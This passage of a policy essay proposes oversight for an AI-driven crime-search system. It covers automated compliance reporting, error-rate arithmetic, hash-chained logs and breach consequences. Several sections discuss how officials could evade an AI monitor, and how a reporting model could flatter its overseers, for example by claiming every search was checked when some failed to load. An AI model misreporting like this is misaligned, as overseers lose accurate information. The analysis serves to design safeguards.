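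Next, the reporting system checks the conditions that need interpretation. It finds that the bank's complaint concerns a borrower with the same surname at a different address. The investigator may have picked the wrong file, the two borrowers may be relatives who took out the loan together, or the complaint may be an excuse to search someone the investigator already had in mind. The system flags the entry, quotes both addresses, names the condition the investigator may have broken, and sends the flag to a human reviewer. The reviewer calls the bank, concludes that it was a mistake, and records the decision with a reason.

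At the end of the quarter, the reporting system drafts a summary that includes this flag and the reviewer's decision. Officials check the draft against the log and sign it, and the system sends it to all recipients at the same time.

People therefore decide whether a doubtful search broke a condition and whether the report is accurate enough to sign. The system should send the notice about the missing approval automatically. An official who could hold it for review could delay it until after an election, and there is little to review because the log records both times. Such a notice should contain only the entry number, the condition and the time, since nobody will have checked it for secrets or the names of innocent people.

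### Fixed rules and judgements

Ordinary software can check whether an investigator had a certificate by comparing a name in the log with a list. The check costs almost nothing and is accurate whenever the log and the list are. Software can also check many of the other conditions drafted so far, including the limit of 20 signed statements a week and the cap of 25,000 people on random searches. Automated audits of police licence-plate searches can apply similar rules.

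Software cannot check in the same way whether the stated purpose was true. An AI model can look through every entry for clues, such as a case file that someone opened a minute before the search, or forty accusations from different people in nearly identical words. That would be too much work for a human team. But the truth depends partly on what the investigator was thinking, and an official who knows which clues the model looks for can avoid leaving them.

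Congress can reduce the number of judgements by tying conditions to recorded facts, as the purpose clause does by requiring an outside document. Software can check that the document existed before the request just by comparing two dates, and it can do this for every search with hardly any errors.

### The case for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI systems will soon perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. They focus mainly on rules for private companies, especially AI developers. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. AI could take over some of that work, such as filing transparency reports, watching for safety incidents, disclosing them and corresponding with regulators. They usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both like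 cheaper compliance because it lowers the cost of any given level of safety.

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, goes further. He expects costs to fall so low that legislators should treat most regulations as having no compliance burden at all. His definition of "burden" covers paperwork and the office work behind it, but not the changes in behaviour that a rule demands. He argues that compliance is mostly fairly simple, routine legal work, which AI models already do well. He adds that if sceptics are right that AI makes too many errors even for this work, governments have more reason to regulate AI. That is a good reply to an AI company that objects to regulation, but it doesn't help a committee that needs its reports to be correct.

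For an approval, the main benefit of cheaper reports is that agencies have less excuse for filing late or thin ones. An agency can usually blame a shortage of staff, sometimes truthfully, but that excuse is much weaker if software can produce the report overnight.

Reports could also be more frequent and more thorough. An automated summary could arrive the day after a search instead of at the end of the quarter. GAO's random sample would usually miss a handful of improper searches. A reporting system would examine every search, though it might not recognise the improper ones.

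O'Keefe and Frazier accept that not every task can be automated. The AI agents they discuss work only on computers, so these agents could not guard a data centre. Some tests need people by design, such as human red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Software also cannot shorten a required waiting period, such as six months before a company releases a model's weights. Ohm adds two other obstacles to automation: rules that require people to deal with one another, such as review by an oversight committee or consultation with the public, and rules too ambiguous to apply.

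Several conditions in the crime-search approval are poorly suited to automation because they protect the public through a delay or a person's involvement. They include the 15 days' notice before a new model is introduced, the second approver, and the investigator who has to read the original mortgage file. If an AI model wrote the approver's reasons, every entry in the log could look perfect even though nobody had thought about the search.

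Automated reporting also removes some useful witnesses. A clerk who compiles reports by hand has to read the records, and may notice that every search from one office concerns a donor to the same party. O'Keefe's case for approvals is based on the loss of people like this clerk, so it would be odd for an approval to remove more of them. Congress could require a few career staff to keep reading entries even if the software seems to work without them.

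Ohm himself warns that cheap compliance may tempt legislators to write rules too complex for people to understand. Suppose an approval had 400 conditions, one AI system checked them, and another summarised the results for a busy committee. The deployment could run for years without any member of Congress knowing what the agency was allowed to do.

### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier's most original proposal is the automatability trigger, a clause that keeps a regulation from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. It is meant as a bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents agree now to accept it later. A fixed starting date could serve the same purpose, but legislators would have to choose it without knowing how fast the tools will improve.

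Their example is an imaginary law that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Companies now rely heavily on human experts to test for this ability, which a small firm might not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could do the job. That system would have to:

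- determine whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly include no more than 1% of the models outside the law, and wrongly exclude no more than 1% of those within it;
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

The figures are placeholders. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous ability might arrive before the tool that detects it, in which case the law would take effect too late. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument in Lawfare, they also admit that the sample text doesn't require the secretary to make the determination. An administration that disliked the law could delay it for years, though Congress could add a provision to prevent this.

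This weakness would be much worse in an approval, because the executive branch would decide when its own duty to report began. The price limit would also have to be a few cents per search, because at $10,000 per evaluation, checking a million searches would cost $10 billion.

Congress could instead make the searches wait until the reporting tool works. The agency would then have a strong reason to get the tool working. Delaying a regulation makes sense for a start-up that might not survive the cost of complying, but an agency that wants to search a million people's records does not need that protection.

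### Results from FedRAMP 20x

The federal government already runs a large programme of machine-readable reporting. FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. By mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and in March 2025 it announced a faster process called 20x. Cloud companies now demonstrate their security with measurable indicators and automated checks instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies in the second pilot to repeat their checks of machine-based resources at least every seven days and their other checks every three months.

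According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the first pilot drew 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, but FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 by the end of September. Automation had made the evidence quicker to produce, but people still had to review it. Companies could also choose their own formats, and the submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing".

The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) noted that reviews went much faster when files had a consistent structure, explained the purpose of each piece of evidence and defined what would count as a failure. The permanent rules of June 2026 require companies to use set formats for much of their data. Congress could avoid the same confusion by specifying a format for the log and the reports in the approval.

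By November 2026, the permanent process had produced seven certifications at a new entry level and one, for the AI company Perplexity, at the middle level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Nearly 100 more products had started the process. These are respectable results, though the first full certification came more than 17 months after the announcement. Automation also doesn't fully explain the faster work at FedRAMP, which said in a review of its year that it had cut the final review in its older process to under 30 days as well (FedRAMP, 2025).

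These figures measure speed and participation, not whether the certified services suffer fewer break-ins. The checks also mostly concern technical facts, such as how a company has configured its systems. FedRAMP's experience is therefore good evidence that software can report on fixed rules, but it provides little evidence about whether software can judge an investigator's purpose.

FedRAMP has also tested whether its urgent messages arrive. In 2025, messages about a government emergency directive failed to reach cloud companies because the companies had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems, so FedRAMP began testing them every quarter. In March 2026, 80% of 635 services replied, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). By the July test, a grace period had ended, and a service that failed to reply could lose its certification. In that test 99% replied, and in a public notice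 FedRAMP (2026) named the ten that had not. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since July was the third test, but the penalty very likely helped. Congress should also test whether it receives its automatic notices, because they are useless if they go to the account of someone who has left the committee.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose the crime-search system runs 1,000,000 searches in a year, of which 1,000 are improper. Suppose the reporting system meets the standard in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample trigger, with an error rate of 1% in each direction. It flags 990 of the improper searches and misses ten. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 proper searches, which is 9,990. The reviewers receive 10,980 flags, and only about 9% of them are for improper searches.

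The 1% standard works better for its intended purpose. If regulators tested 200 AI models, two of them dangerous, they would expect about two correct flags and two false ones, and experts could easily re-examine all four models. The standard works badly for searches because proper searches outnumber improper ones by 999 to 1.

| Improper searches in a million | Improper searches missed | Proper searches flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
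|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.01% raises the share of flags that are correct from 9% to 91%. A tenfold increase in misses after that hardly changes this share, but it leaves 90 more improper searches undetected. The last row shows a small vendetta in an otherwise honest agency, where about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong even with the better system.

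The workload is manageable. At half an hour each, 10,980 flags would take about 5,500 hours, or three to four full-time reviewers. The bigger problem is that after dismissing nine flags out of ten for several months, reviewers may start dismissing the tenth without much thought. An official whose search was flagged could also point out, correctly, that most flags are wrong.

Requiring two reporting systems to agree can reduce wrong flags. If each has 1% error rates and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only about 100 of the proper searches and about 980 of the improper ones. The pair will therefore miss about 20 improper searches, where a single system would miss about ten. But if the two systems make the same mistakes, the second will not remove any wrong flags.

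Only a large test can show that wrong flags are this rare. In 1,000 proper searches, a system that wrongly flags 0.01% of them would probably produce no wrong flags, but a system with ten times that rate might well produce none either. In 30,000 proper searches, the first system would produce about three wrong flags and the second about 30.

The miss rate is harder to measure, because testers can include only the kinds of abuse they have thought of. A system might catch 99% of the improper searches in a test but far fewer of those that a clever official has made to look proper.

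### Missing and altered entries

A reporting system can check only what the log contains. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) addresses a similar problem in its design for software that would continually check whether an AI system complies with the law. The part that does the checking, called the "Inspector", needs complete and current information, and someone must be able to verify any information that comes from an untrusted source. If anything relevant is missing, the Inspector may pass a system that breaks the law, which Marino and Lane consider the worse kind of error. They also describe verifying information without direct access to the underlying data as an open problem.

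Their work is a specification for researchers to build and test against, so it has no results yet from a working system. For use in an approval, it also needs to change so that the reporting system can read the log but never write to it. A Mechanic would be dangerous in that system, because software that can correct a log entry can also erase one.

An agency could still alter the log itself, but hash chains make this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 501, which then fails to match the copy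 in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

An agency that controls the log could alter entry 500 and recalculate every later hash within seconds, so someone outside the agency has to hold a copy of a recent hash. If the agency sends GAO the latest hash every hour, it cannot later change any entry made before a hash was sent without creating a mismatch. GAO does not need to see the entries, and the hash reveals nothing useful about them. If someone switched the log off, GAO would notice the missing hash within an hour.

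Hash chains cannot detect an entry that was false when someone wrote it, or a search that never entered the log. To find missing searches, Congress needs a count from outside the log. The agencies and companies that supply the data could each record how many requests they received from the crime-search system. If their records show 1,003,000 requests and the log accounts for 1,000,000, somebody has to explain the other 3,000. Courts could also count warrant applications. The suppliers could not count searches if the agency first copied all their data onto its own computers. The storage system would then have to keep the count, under the control of someone outside the investigating office.

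### Errors and bias in the reporting system

Even with a perfect log, an agency that controls its own reporting system could influence the results without writing anything false. Suppose the system scores each search by how doubtful it looks and flags every score above 50. The agency could remove many of those flags by raising the threshold to 80.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed a broader version of this worry, that companies would learn to satisfy the automated check and neglect the purpose of the rule. Frazier replied that companies would have little reason to do so, because the tool would only take over background tasks and would not reward them for a good result. O'Keefe largely agreed. But their own paper suggests rewards for firms that use an approved tool properly, such as fewer inspections or a presumption of compliance. They would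 deny these to a firm that misled or manipulated the tool, though someone would first have to discover the deception.

Frazier's reply would not apply to the crime-search agency. The agency has a lot to gain from clean reports, since Congress may use them to decide whether to renew the approval. A report with no flags should therefore not create a legal presumption that the agency complied.

AI-written reports may also be too flattering. For instance, an AI could write that the system had checked all searches when 8% of the entries had failed to load. The best protection is to have ordinary software calculate every figure and to require each factual sentence to cite the log entries that support it.

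An accurate report can still bury its main finding, for example by mentioning only on page 40 that one office supplied half of all accusations. If the same model both writes the justifications for searches and judges them, it may be too likely to approve its own reasoning. Testers should check for both faults on realistic logs before anyone relies on the system.

Training can also bias the model that writes the reports. Developers often train a model by having a grader score its answers, and the model may learn to produce whatever the grader prefers. If the agency's managers scored draft reports during training and gave higher marks to those that caused them less trouble, the model might learn to produce reports that suit the managers, even after Congress had become its official reader. People outside the agency should score the drafts and give high marks to those that find real violations.

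Using different models for searching and reporting reduces the risk that both will miss the same kinds of misuse, but doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. The two systems could both accept a well-written false justification for the same reason. Testers can measure the remaining risk by giving both systems the same set of improper searches and counting how many get past both.

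### Who should run the reporting system

The agency could run the reporting AI most cheaply because it already holds the records and its staff understand the cases. Nobody would have to copy sensitive files to another office. But the agency also has the most to hide. Hiring an outside assessor might not solve that problem. In the older FedRAMP process, cloud companies pay the assessors who check them, and ProPublica found from internal documents and interviews that FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product despite doubts about its security.

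An inspector general has broad access to the agency's records and does not run the investigations, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. Automation helps a little because the software will still send its notices after a dismissal. A compliant successor could later change the software's settings, so someone else has to be able to see when they change.

Congress has the strongest motive to look for abuse, at least when different parties control it and the White House. But with a live copy of the log, members of Congress could see whom the government was investigating, including their rivals and friends. GAO is a better choice within the legislative branch. It has experience with secret records, and its head serves a 15-year term, which outlasts any one president. Its staff would still need the agency's cooperation to understand individual cases.

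Federal judges are more independent than any of these. But courts decide disputes that others bring, and they have no staff to run a monitoring system. Judges might also have to hear a case about a search that their own system had cleared. Courts are better suited to deciding whether a disputed entry should stay secret.

It is probably best for the inspector general to run the reporting system and for GAO to hold the hashes, test the system and approve changes to it. An official who wanted to hide a search would then have to keep it out of both the system's reports and the counts that the data suppliers send to GAO.

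### An automation clause for the crime-search system

The automation clause might read like this, with figures chosen only for illustration.

1. *Start.* No one may use the crime-search system on real people's records until GAO certifies that the reporting system has passed the tests in item 6. If the reporting system later fails, staff shall meet every reporting duty by hand until it works again.
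2. *Log.* The crime-search system shall complete a log entry before it returns any result. Each entry shall contain the hash of the entry before it. The system shall send the latest hash to GAO and the inspector general every hour, even if there have been no searches. Every supplier of data shall send GAO a monthly count of the requests it received.
3. *Separation.* The inspector general shall run the reporting system on computers that the investigating agency cannot alter. The reporting system may read the log but not change it. Its AI model shall come from a different developer than the crime-search system's.
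4. *Fixed rules.* Ordinary software shall check every entry against each condition that needs no judgement. It shall send a notice of any breach to the recipients within 24 hours, containing only the entry number, the condition and the time. No one may delay or edit the notice.
5. *Judgements.* The AI model shall flag doubtful entries and state the condition and the evidence. A career employee of the inspector general shall decide each flag within 14 days and record a reason. Each quarter GAO shall re-examine 200 flags that reviewers dismissed and 200 entries that the model did not flag, all drawn at random.
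6. *Tests.* Before the first search and every six months afterwards, GAO shall test the reporting system on invented entries. To pass, the system must flag at least 285 of 300 improper searches and no more than three of 30,000 proper ones.
7. *Reports.* Ordinary software shall calculate every figure. Each factual statement that an AI model drafts shall cite the log entries that support it. The absence of a flag creates no presumption that a search was lawful.
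8. *Changes.* No one may change the reporting system's model, instructions or thresholds until GAO has repeated the tests and given the recipients 15 days' notice.

Item 4 will sometimes embarrass the agency unfairly. If a clock is wrong by five minutes, the software could report a hundred approvals as missing when they were not. The agency could send a correction, but it should not be able to withdraw the original notice. Otherwise it could dismiss real breaches as clock errors before anyone outside had seen them.

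The limit on wrong flags in item 6 may be too strict. A limit of three in 30,000 is workable only if people agree almost perfectly on which searches are proper, and two experienced lawyers would probably disagree about more than one search in 10,000. GAO could partly avoid this problem by testing only clear cases, but real searches would include unclear ones. If no reporting system could pass, item 1 would keep the crime-search system switched off indefinitely.

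Congress could relax the limit to 30 wrong flags in 30,000. If 1,000 of a million searches were improper, a system that barely passed would produce about 950 right flags and 1,000 wrong ones. One full-time reviewer could spend nearly 50 minutes on each flag, and enough of the flags would be right to keep the reviewer paying attention.

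## What happens when a condition is broken

An accurate report of an improper search will not prevent another unless the approval sets a consequence for the breach. For particularly risky systems, O'Keefe suggests that failing to comply with any required safeguard should void the approval. He also recommends penalties for officials and vendors, and liberal use of sunsets, which end an approval on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress could also cut funding, require disciplinary action, and bar the resulting evidence from court. The effect of these measures depends heavily on who must act to trigger them.

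| Consequence | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | Nobody | It comes on a fixed date, however bad the breach |
| Automatic loss of the approval | Nobody, if a recorded fact triggers it | It is too severe for small breaches |
| Loss of funds | Budget officials | The agency may pay from another account |
| Discipline | Usually the agency | The agency may have ordered the breach |
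| Criminal penalties | The Justice Department | It may run the system itself |
| Vendor penalties | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Congress can forgive the vendor later |
| Exclusion of evidence | A judge, when a defendant asks | It helps only people who face a case |

### Automatic loss of the approval

Because of the default ban, anyone who knowingly runs a search after the approval ends commits an offence. Congress doesn't have to vote again, so there is no bill for the president to veto.

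It may be hard to tell when the approval has ended. If the agency denies the breach, its operators will carry on, and an honest investigator won't know whether the next search is a crime. Congress cannot let one of its committees decide, because the Supreme Court has barred legislative vetoes. If the statute doesn't specify who decides, the agency's own lawyers will. Congress could instead provide that approval ends when the audit log shows a particular fact, such as a search with no case number, and send disputes to a court with a short deadline to rule.

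Voiding the approval for any breach would also end almost every deployment quickly. If operators made one honest mistake in every 100,000 searches, an agency running a million searches a year would have a breach about every five weeks. Its approval would probably be void before it sent its first quarterly report. I doubt anyone would let this happen. Officials would avoid calling the mistakes breaches, and members of Congress who liked the system would go along with it.

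When a report is late, it makes sense to stop new searches until it arrives, and to revoke the approval only for deliberate misuse or concealment. A complete report that arrives three days late does almost no harm, but an agency that holds one back until after an election could be concealing a hundred forbidden searches. Congress can't know which has happened until it has the report.

Voiding an approval gets harder once the agency depends on the system. If prosecutors can handle 500 mortgage cases a year and each takes 200 hours to investigate by hand, the agency would need about 63 investigators to do the work without the system. If it has cut its staff to 25, it could investigate only 200 cases a year, and it would tell Congress that 300 fraudsters a year would go free.

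According to GAO's *Testimony before the House Committee on the Budget* (2021), some agencies once did something similar with money, spending a full year's funds in the first few months, making further commitments, and then asking Congress for more. Congress felt it had to pay. It passed the Antideficiency Act to stop this, and O'Keefe models his penalties on that act.

### The record of the Antideficiency Act

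The act, whose oldest provisions date from 1870, forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated or to spend it early. Individual officials who break it face discipline, up to dismissal. Those who break it knowingly and wilfully also face up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes* (2024) explains that an employee who faces these penalties may push back against an improper order.

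Agencies must immediately report every violation of the Antideficiency Act to the president and Congress, with a copy to GAO. Since 2005 they have reported fewer than thirty violations a year, and sometimes fewer than ten. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2024) contains nine reports, one of which corrected an older report, and its *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) contains another nine.

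Most of these cases seem to result from disorganization. The Army National Guard overspent by $102 million on bonuses after its tracking system went offline. The Department of Homeland Security spent about $9 million over one winter holiday before sending Congress a required plan, partly because staff overlooked their emails.

Three of the 2025 cases involved a missing notice or approval. The National Science Foundation, for example, broke the act by spending $38,667 on equipment for its director's office without first telling Congress, which had made advance notice a condition of the money. The act sets the same maximum penalties for a missed notice and a $102 million overspend, so officials have to distinguish between them when they choose the punishment.

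Agencies have rarely disciplined employees for violating the Antideficiency Act. The only discipline recorded was one verbal counselling in the 2025 reports and one oral admonishment in the 2024 reports. In 2016, American Action Forum's *The Antideficiency Act* found that agencies had suspended or removed eight employees in ten years. Delay is part of the reason. In four of the nine 2025 cases, officials responsible for the violation had left or retired by the time of the report. In three, the report came more than five years after the violation, past the usual time limit for a federal prosecution.

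The Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026). This may be because the threat of prosecution works. *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes* cites a study of hundreds of violations reported between 2006 and 2017, which found that most were minor and that the people responsible apparently felt safe reporting themselves. Government shutdowns are stronger evidence. When funding lapsed in October 2025, agencies sent much of their staff home for 42 full days, mainly because of the act. But the agencies were following the executive branch's own interpretation of it. They had generally kept working through funding gaps until 1980, when the attorney general read the act as requiring them to stop.

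The Antideficiency Act has worked much less well when the White House wanted the violation. Under *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025), instructions from the White House budget office (OMB), agencies must clear each report with OMB before sending it to Congress. If the Government Accountability Office (GAO) finds a violation, the agency and OMB decide together whether one occurred. OMB also tells agencies not to ask GAO for decisions.

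An agency can take years to report a violation. During the 2018–19 government shutdown, an under-secretary of agriculture directed the Farm Service Agency to bring county staff back to work. GAO ruled in June 2020 that this was illegal. The department did not report the violation until 16 January 2025, more than four years after the ruling.

In the 2025 shutdown, the Pentagon paid troops with money from research, procurement and housing accounts. The administration said this was legal, but critics called it an unprecedented violation. President Trump gave the order, so a prosecution would have required his own Justice Department to act against it. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, told Axios that the act's criminal penalties, long its strength, had become its weakness (*Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law*, 2025).

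A later administration could still prosecute within five years. But Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) points out that the Biden administration brought no prosecutions, although GAO had accused the previous administration of several violations. A departing president can also pardon the officials involved.

An administration can also use the penalties against Congress. The budget office can attach binding footnotes to its instructions for spending money, and an employee who ignores one risks punishment under the act. In 2019 the office used such footnotes to hold back aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Similarly, if an honest operator of the crime-search system refused to run a political search, an administration could threaten to prosecute that operator over a technical mistake.

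Copying the Antideficiency Act would probably work well against careless operators, but it would do little if the White House ordered a search of opposition donors.

### Warning, correction, suspension and loss

Congress could require several steps before the agency loses its approval. The agency would first receive notice of a breach and a fixed time to correct it, called a cure period. If it did not correct the breach in that time, or if the breach was serious, it would have to stop new searches. It would lose the approval only after the worst breaches.

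| Breach | If any breach voids the approval | With graduated steps |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly report is ten days late | The deployment ends | New searches stop until the report arrives |
| One search starts five minutes before the second approval | The deployment ends | The agency has 14 days to correct the cause |
| An official runs 400 searches outside the log | The deployment ends, if the agency admits it | New searches stop, and a court decides whether the approval ends |

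Graduated steps make it safer to admit a mistake. An analyst who knows that one error will shut down the whole system, and perhaps put 40 colleagues out of work, has a strong reason to say nothing. Self-reporting under the Antideficiency Act may depend on the law's mild punishments, but these do little to deter someone who breaks it on purpose.

A cure period suits faults that the agency can fix, such as a missing report or a broken clock. Deleting the results of a prohibited search doesn't undo it, because the investigator has already read them. An agency could also abuse the cure period by committing the same breach every month and correcting it on the last permitted day, so the law needs to count repeated breaches even when the agency has cured each one.

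Suspension is likely to be the most useful step because Congress can make it automatic and its effects would be tolerable. Investigators could still finish cases that rest on lawful searches, and a court could lift the suspension if the log turned out to be wrong.

### Money, vendors and evidence

Congress has traditionally restrained presidents by cutting off money, but presidents have found ways around this. In 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for a border wall. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) recounts that President Trump announced on the day he signed the bill that he had found up to $8.1 billion elsewhere. The resulting lawsuits were still unresolved when President Biden cancelled the plan. An AI system would be even harder to stop by cutting its funding, because running it costs far less than building it. According to a commentary in Lawfare, law enforcement can also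 continue through a government shutdown under an exception for emergencies.

It also matters which law contains the funding ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department accepts that spending in breach of a condition violates the Antideficiency Act only if the condition is in the law that provides the money. GAO applies the act to conditions in other laws as well. A funding ban in an approval might therefore carry none of the act's penalties. Congress could put the ban in an appropriations act instead, but courts usually presume that such provisions last only one year. The simplest solution is for the approval to state that spending on the system in breach of its terms violates the Antideficiency Act.

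Vendors may fear penalties more than officials do, because a company expects to outlast the president it works for. But Congress can later shield vendors from those penalties. In 2008 it gave retroactive immunity to telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks, which ended dozens of lawsuits. Barring a vendor from new contracts immediately after a violation would leave Congress less time to step in, though the executive branch normally decides which vendors to bar.

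Excluding evidence has the great advantage of putting the decision in the hands of a judge. But judges are reluctant to exclude evidence merely because the government broke a statute, so Congress has to require it expressly. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a Navy investigator scanned file-sharing computers across Washington State for child pornography and identified a civilian suspect. A federal appeals court held that the investigator had violated the limits on military help to the police, but it let prosecutors use the evidence. The wiretap law, by contrast, expressly bars the use of illegally intercepted calls.

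Excluding evidence lets some guilty people go free. It also does nothing for someone who loses a job because an official leaked the results of a search, and little for a defendant who pleads guilty before learning how the case began.

### Who could go to court

The Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, might itself be running the crime-search system. An inspector general can investigate and refer a case to prosecutors but cannot bring charges. The president can also leave the inspector general's post empty. At the Justice Department, a deputy "performing the duties" of inspector general signed the *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2026.

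GAO can sue an agency for records after two waiting periods of 20 days. It can also sue to release money that a president unlawfully withholds, but it cannot sue when an agency overspends. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 5220* describes a bill that would let GAO sue over continuing violations of the Antideficiency Act. In 2021, GAO asked Congress to require the Justice Department to report each year whether it had brought charges for any reported violation. GAO depends on Congress for its budget, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, has criticised a proposal that would cut GAO's staff by a quarter.

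Giving GAO the power to sue could prevent others from suing. A D.C. Circuit panel held that organisations whose foreign-aid grants the administration had cut off could not sue under the law against withholding funds, because Congress had left such suits to GAO. The panel later clarified that its ruling applied only to suits under that law. Even so, an approval should say that providing one way to sue does not rule out others.

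Private plaintiffs need standing, which means they must show that they have suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court could remedy it. Secrecy makes the first two very hard to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court threw out the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. The government had told the court that people it prosecuted would be notified of the surveillance and could challenge it themselves. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving this notice.

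Even proof of a search might not give someone standing to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses. The other 6,332 had no standing over the false marks because those had stayed in the company's files. The crime-search agency could argue that a search nobody acted on is harmless too. A plaintiff could answer that secretly going through someone's records is an invasion of privacy, which courts have long treated as an injury. It is uncertain which argument would succeed.

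Congress can solve part of this problem by requiring notice. The wiretap law generally requires the government to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge allows a delay. An approval could require similar notice for searches of named people. It would also have to let them sue the United States, which is otherwise immune, and set minimum damages, since few people could put a dollar figure on the harm from a search of their mortgage file.

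Whistleblowers can already sue government contractors under the False Claims Act, which gives them a share of any money the government recovers. They don't need to have been harmed themselves, because they sue on the government's behalf. A vendor's engineer who knew the company was billing the government for illegal searches might sue under the Act, although the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss the case.

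### Sunsets

A sunset clause ends an approval without a prosecutor, plaintiff or admission of guilt. It also keeps the burden on the system's supporters, as the default ban did. They have to win a majority again, and they will want good reports to show. The US Constitution reflects a similar suspicion of armies, limiting their funding to two years at a time.

The need for regular renewal can influence an agency long before the deadline, but only if members of Congress are willing to use the leverage it gives them. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* argues that annual funding influenced agencies in this way for generations. Agencies often followed even the informal wishes of the committees that funded them, because they expected to suffer the next year if they didn't. The article says this is now breaking down. The current administration has withheld money on a huge scale and GAO has found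 violations, but the committees have mostly remained passive.

The Patriot Act's deadlines forced a real decision once members of Congress and the public knew how the government was using the surveillance powers up for renewal. Before that, renewal was close to routine. In 2001 Congress set an end date for 16 of the act's surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, Section 215, while the government secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. When the next deadline came in June 2015, the power lapsed briefly, and Congress restored it only after banning bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

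Deadlines also create pressure to renew. An agency can warn that people will die if an authorisation lapses, and leaders can attach a short extension to a must-pass bill, as happened when Section 702 came up for renewal. Sometimes Congress lets an authorisation expire but keeps funding the programme. It spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year this way, so an approval should state that funding the system does not renew the approval.

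A sunset clause can also end oversight while the activity it covers continues. After Watergate, Congress passed a law creating independent counsels to investigate senior officials, but the law had an end date, and Congress let it expire in 1999. The recent defence laws also set end dates for some of the bodies that oversee military AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon team responsible for assessing AI models ends on 31 December 2030. The Pentagon can keep using the models after that date. When an approval expires, the permission should end, but the log, the reports and the penalties should remain.

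### A breach clause for the crime-search system

Congress could combine these consequences in the following clause, where the numbers are again only illustrative.

1. *Late reports.* If a report is more than five days late, or GAO receives no hash for 24 hours, the agency shall run no new searches until it arrives.
2. *Minor breaches.* The agency shall correct the cause of any other breach within 14 days and delete any results it was not entitled to. If it fails to do so, or commits more than 25 minor breaches in a quarter, it shall run no new searches for 30 days.
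3. *Serious breaches.* A serious breach is a search outside the log or the permitted purposes, a change to the log, the deliberate disabling of a safeguard, or obedience to a forbidden direction. Once the log or a supplier's count shows one, the agency shall run no new searches for 60 days. A federal court may end the suspension early, and shall rule on any dispute within 30 days.
4. *Loss.* The approval ends if a court finds that a senior official wilfully ordered or concealed a serious breach, or that the agency knowingly ran a search during a suspension. Only an act of Congress may restore it.
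5. *People.* The board that issues operators' certificates shall suspend those of the people responsible for a serious breach within seven days. Wilful breach carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors may bring charges for ten years. Nobody may punish an employee for an honest mistake that the employee reports within seven days. The Justice Department shall tell Congress each year whom it charged and why it declined other cases.
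6. *Money and vendors.* Spending on searches during a suspension, or after the approval ends, violates the Antideficiency Act. A vendor that knowingly supports such searches shall repay its fees for that period and may receive no federal contract for five years.
7. *Evidence.* No court or agency may use the results of a serious breach against anyone except the people who committed it. Prosecutors shall tell every defendant, before any plea, whether the system contributed to the case.
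8. *Notice and lawsuits.* The agency shall notify each person it searched for by name within 90 days after the case closes, or two years after the search if that is earlier. A judge may allow a delay. The subject of a seriously improper search may sue the United States for at least $10,000. GAO may sue to enforce any condition, and neither right limits the other.
9. *Sunset.* The approval ends after two years, and an appropriation does not renew it. GAO shall publish an assessment six months before that date. Investigators may finish cases that began with lawful searches. The duties to keep the log, report breaches and notify people continue, as do the penalties.
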